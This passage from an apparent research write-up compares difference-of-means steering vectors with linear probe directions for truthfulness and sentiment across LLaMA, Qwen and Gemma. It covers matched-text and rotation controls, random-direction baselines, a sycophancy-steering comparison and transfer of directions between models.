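For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the prediction is almost exact at 10τ and 100τ. At τ it is too high, so the part of the probe direction perpendicular to δ seems to slightly counteract the intended change there.

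The ratio can exceed 1 even if the perpendicular component does not help. In Qwen, the prediction for truthfulness at 100τ is 1.11 because that direction disturbs neutral text less than δ does, which allows a longer step. This also explains part of the gain for sentiment. At 100τ, the predicted gain over δ is 12% in LLaMA and 19% in Qwen, while the measured gains are 29% and 51%. The rest must come from the perpendicular component or from effects that a linear approximation misses.

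In all six cases, the correlation between predicted and measured effects across the 14 directions is between 0.91 and 1.00. These values overstate the fit because correlation ignores scale. For truthfulness in Gemma, the correlation is 0.91 even though the measured effects in the table are nearly twice the predicted ones.

Sadeghi and Becker attribute Gemma's low predictions to a large component of δ that neither separates the classes nor steers. To see how this would lower the predictions, let δ = (1, 1) and suppose that only the first entry affects the output. The direction w = (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with δ, so for steps of equal length, its predicted effect is 0.71 times that of δ. Its actual effect is 1.41 times that of δ, because its whole length is in the first entry. If this explanation is right, removing some of the noisiest axes from Gemma's δ should make it better at both separating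 the classes and steering.

Luo and colleagues separately tested how steering depends on the angle to δ. They took a difference of means meant to reduce sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken claims) at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 other directions at equal KL divergence. A third of these were random, a third were random combinations of the eight axes along which the activations vary most, and a third came from averaging the pair differences after flipping the signs of randomly chosen ones.

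The fully random directions had 26.5% of the effect of δ on average, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73%. If only the component along δ mattered and the steps were equally long, these figures would be near zero and 30%. Reversing δ reversed its effect almost completely. Luo and colleagues used a much larger budget, about 0.1 nats over 16 tokens, so the other directions may have come closer to δ's effect partly because effects stop growing as the steps get longer. They calculated the cosines after the experiment, for one behaviour at one layer, and did not test a classifier's direction.

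Cosine with δ is evidently a poor guide to steering strength when directions come from different sources. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ but steered only about a fifth to a quarter as well as δ in LLaMA and Qwen. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the directions in *SteerCheck* lie along axes where activations vary a lot, whereas the probe turns away from them.

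Since random directions scored high, it is also unclear whether a truthfulness probe with 21% of the effect of δ does anything specific to truth. Sadeghi and Becker included no random direction in their truthfulness curves, but they did include one for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a trivia question. In LLaMA, steering towards "unknown" along δ raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points on questions that the model had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently. The probe direction raised it by 32 points and a random direction by 7. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe had almost the same effect as δ (28 against 30 points, and 18 against 18), and both had a much larger effect than the random direction. Truthfulness is thus the only one of the three concepts for which the best probe steered much worse than δ in more than one model.

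### Matched texts

In the main experiment, the probe and the steering step used different texts. The sentiment probe took the first 120 words of a review as input, while the steering prompt contained 24 words and the phrase about the overall experience. The truthfulness prompts began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, but the probe's texts did not include this instruction.

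Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control with the same text format for both operations. The table shows effects relative to that of δ, so 1 means an equal effect. For the last two columns, they chose λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ, main | λ = τ, matched | Chosen λ, main | Chosen λ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
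| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The steering optimum remained closer to δ than the reading optimum in all six cases. But for sentiment, the gain from an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became much weaker than δ. Most of the apparent difference between sentiment and truthfulness therefore came from computing the directions on full reviews and applying them to short prompts. A covariance estimated on the steering prompts may capture features specific to those prompts, but the control also shortened the text used to compute δ, so it does not isolate the cause.

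The result was reversed for truthfulness in Gemma. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as δ, even though it was among the best probes. Without the instruction, its effect fell from about 0.36 to 0.25, but the effect of δ fell further, from 0.56 to 0.19, which made δ a weak steering vector. The best steering direction lay between 3τ and 10τ, still further along the path than the best probe, so this ordering can hold even when a good probe steers better than δ.

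All the truthfulness results also come from one dataset. Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions on some TruthfulQA questions and tested them on others, so the results could depend on habits of the people who wrote the answers. The experiment does not show whether the same λ would be best for statements about cities or translations.

Another control replaced addition with rotation, which turns each activation towards w without changing its length. A gate weakened or cancelled the rotation when the activation already pointed along w. In the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to reach the budget, the steering optimum was again closer to δ than the reading optimum was. For truthfulness, intermediate directions now beat δ by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen.

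These gains are hard to interpret because the gate responded differently to the two kinds of text. In LLaMA at λ = 10τ, it was twice as open on the questions as on the Wikipedia sentences (0.43 against 0.21), while for δ it was similarly open on both. The intermediate direction was therefore applied more strongly on the questions for the same measured side effect.

### Moving the directions to another model

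Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted a linear map M from the activations of model A to those of model B on neutral text, and a separate map N from B back to A. A steering vector is a displacement, so it becomes Mδ in the new model. A probe is a set of weights, and its score on A's activations is approximately

w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B

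up to a constant, so its counterpart in B is Nᵀw.

Across the 12 combinations of concept and ordered pair of models, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. Transferred difference-of-means vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and in 11 combinations they kept less than the probe did. Nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive, however, by the criteria set in advance. AUROC also changes little near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker converted it to the distance between the class means in standard deviations, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was more than the vectors kept in nine combinations. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

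Gemma's δ gives the clearest evidence that the two uses need different treatment. It had 62% to 81% of the steering effect of LLaMA's and Qwen's own δ vectors when mapped into those models as a displacement, but −13% to 7% when mapped as a set of probe weights.
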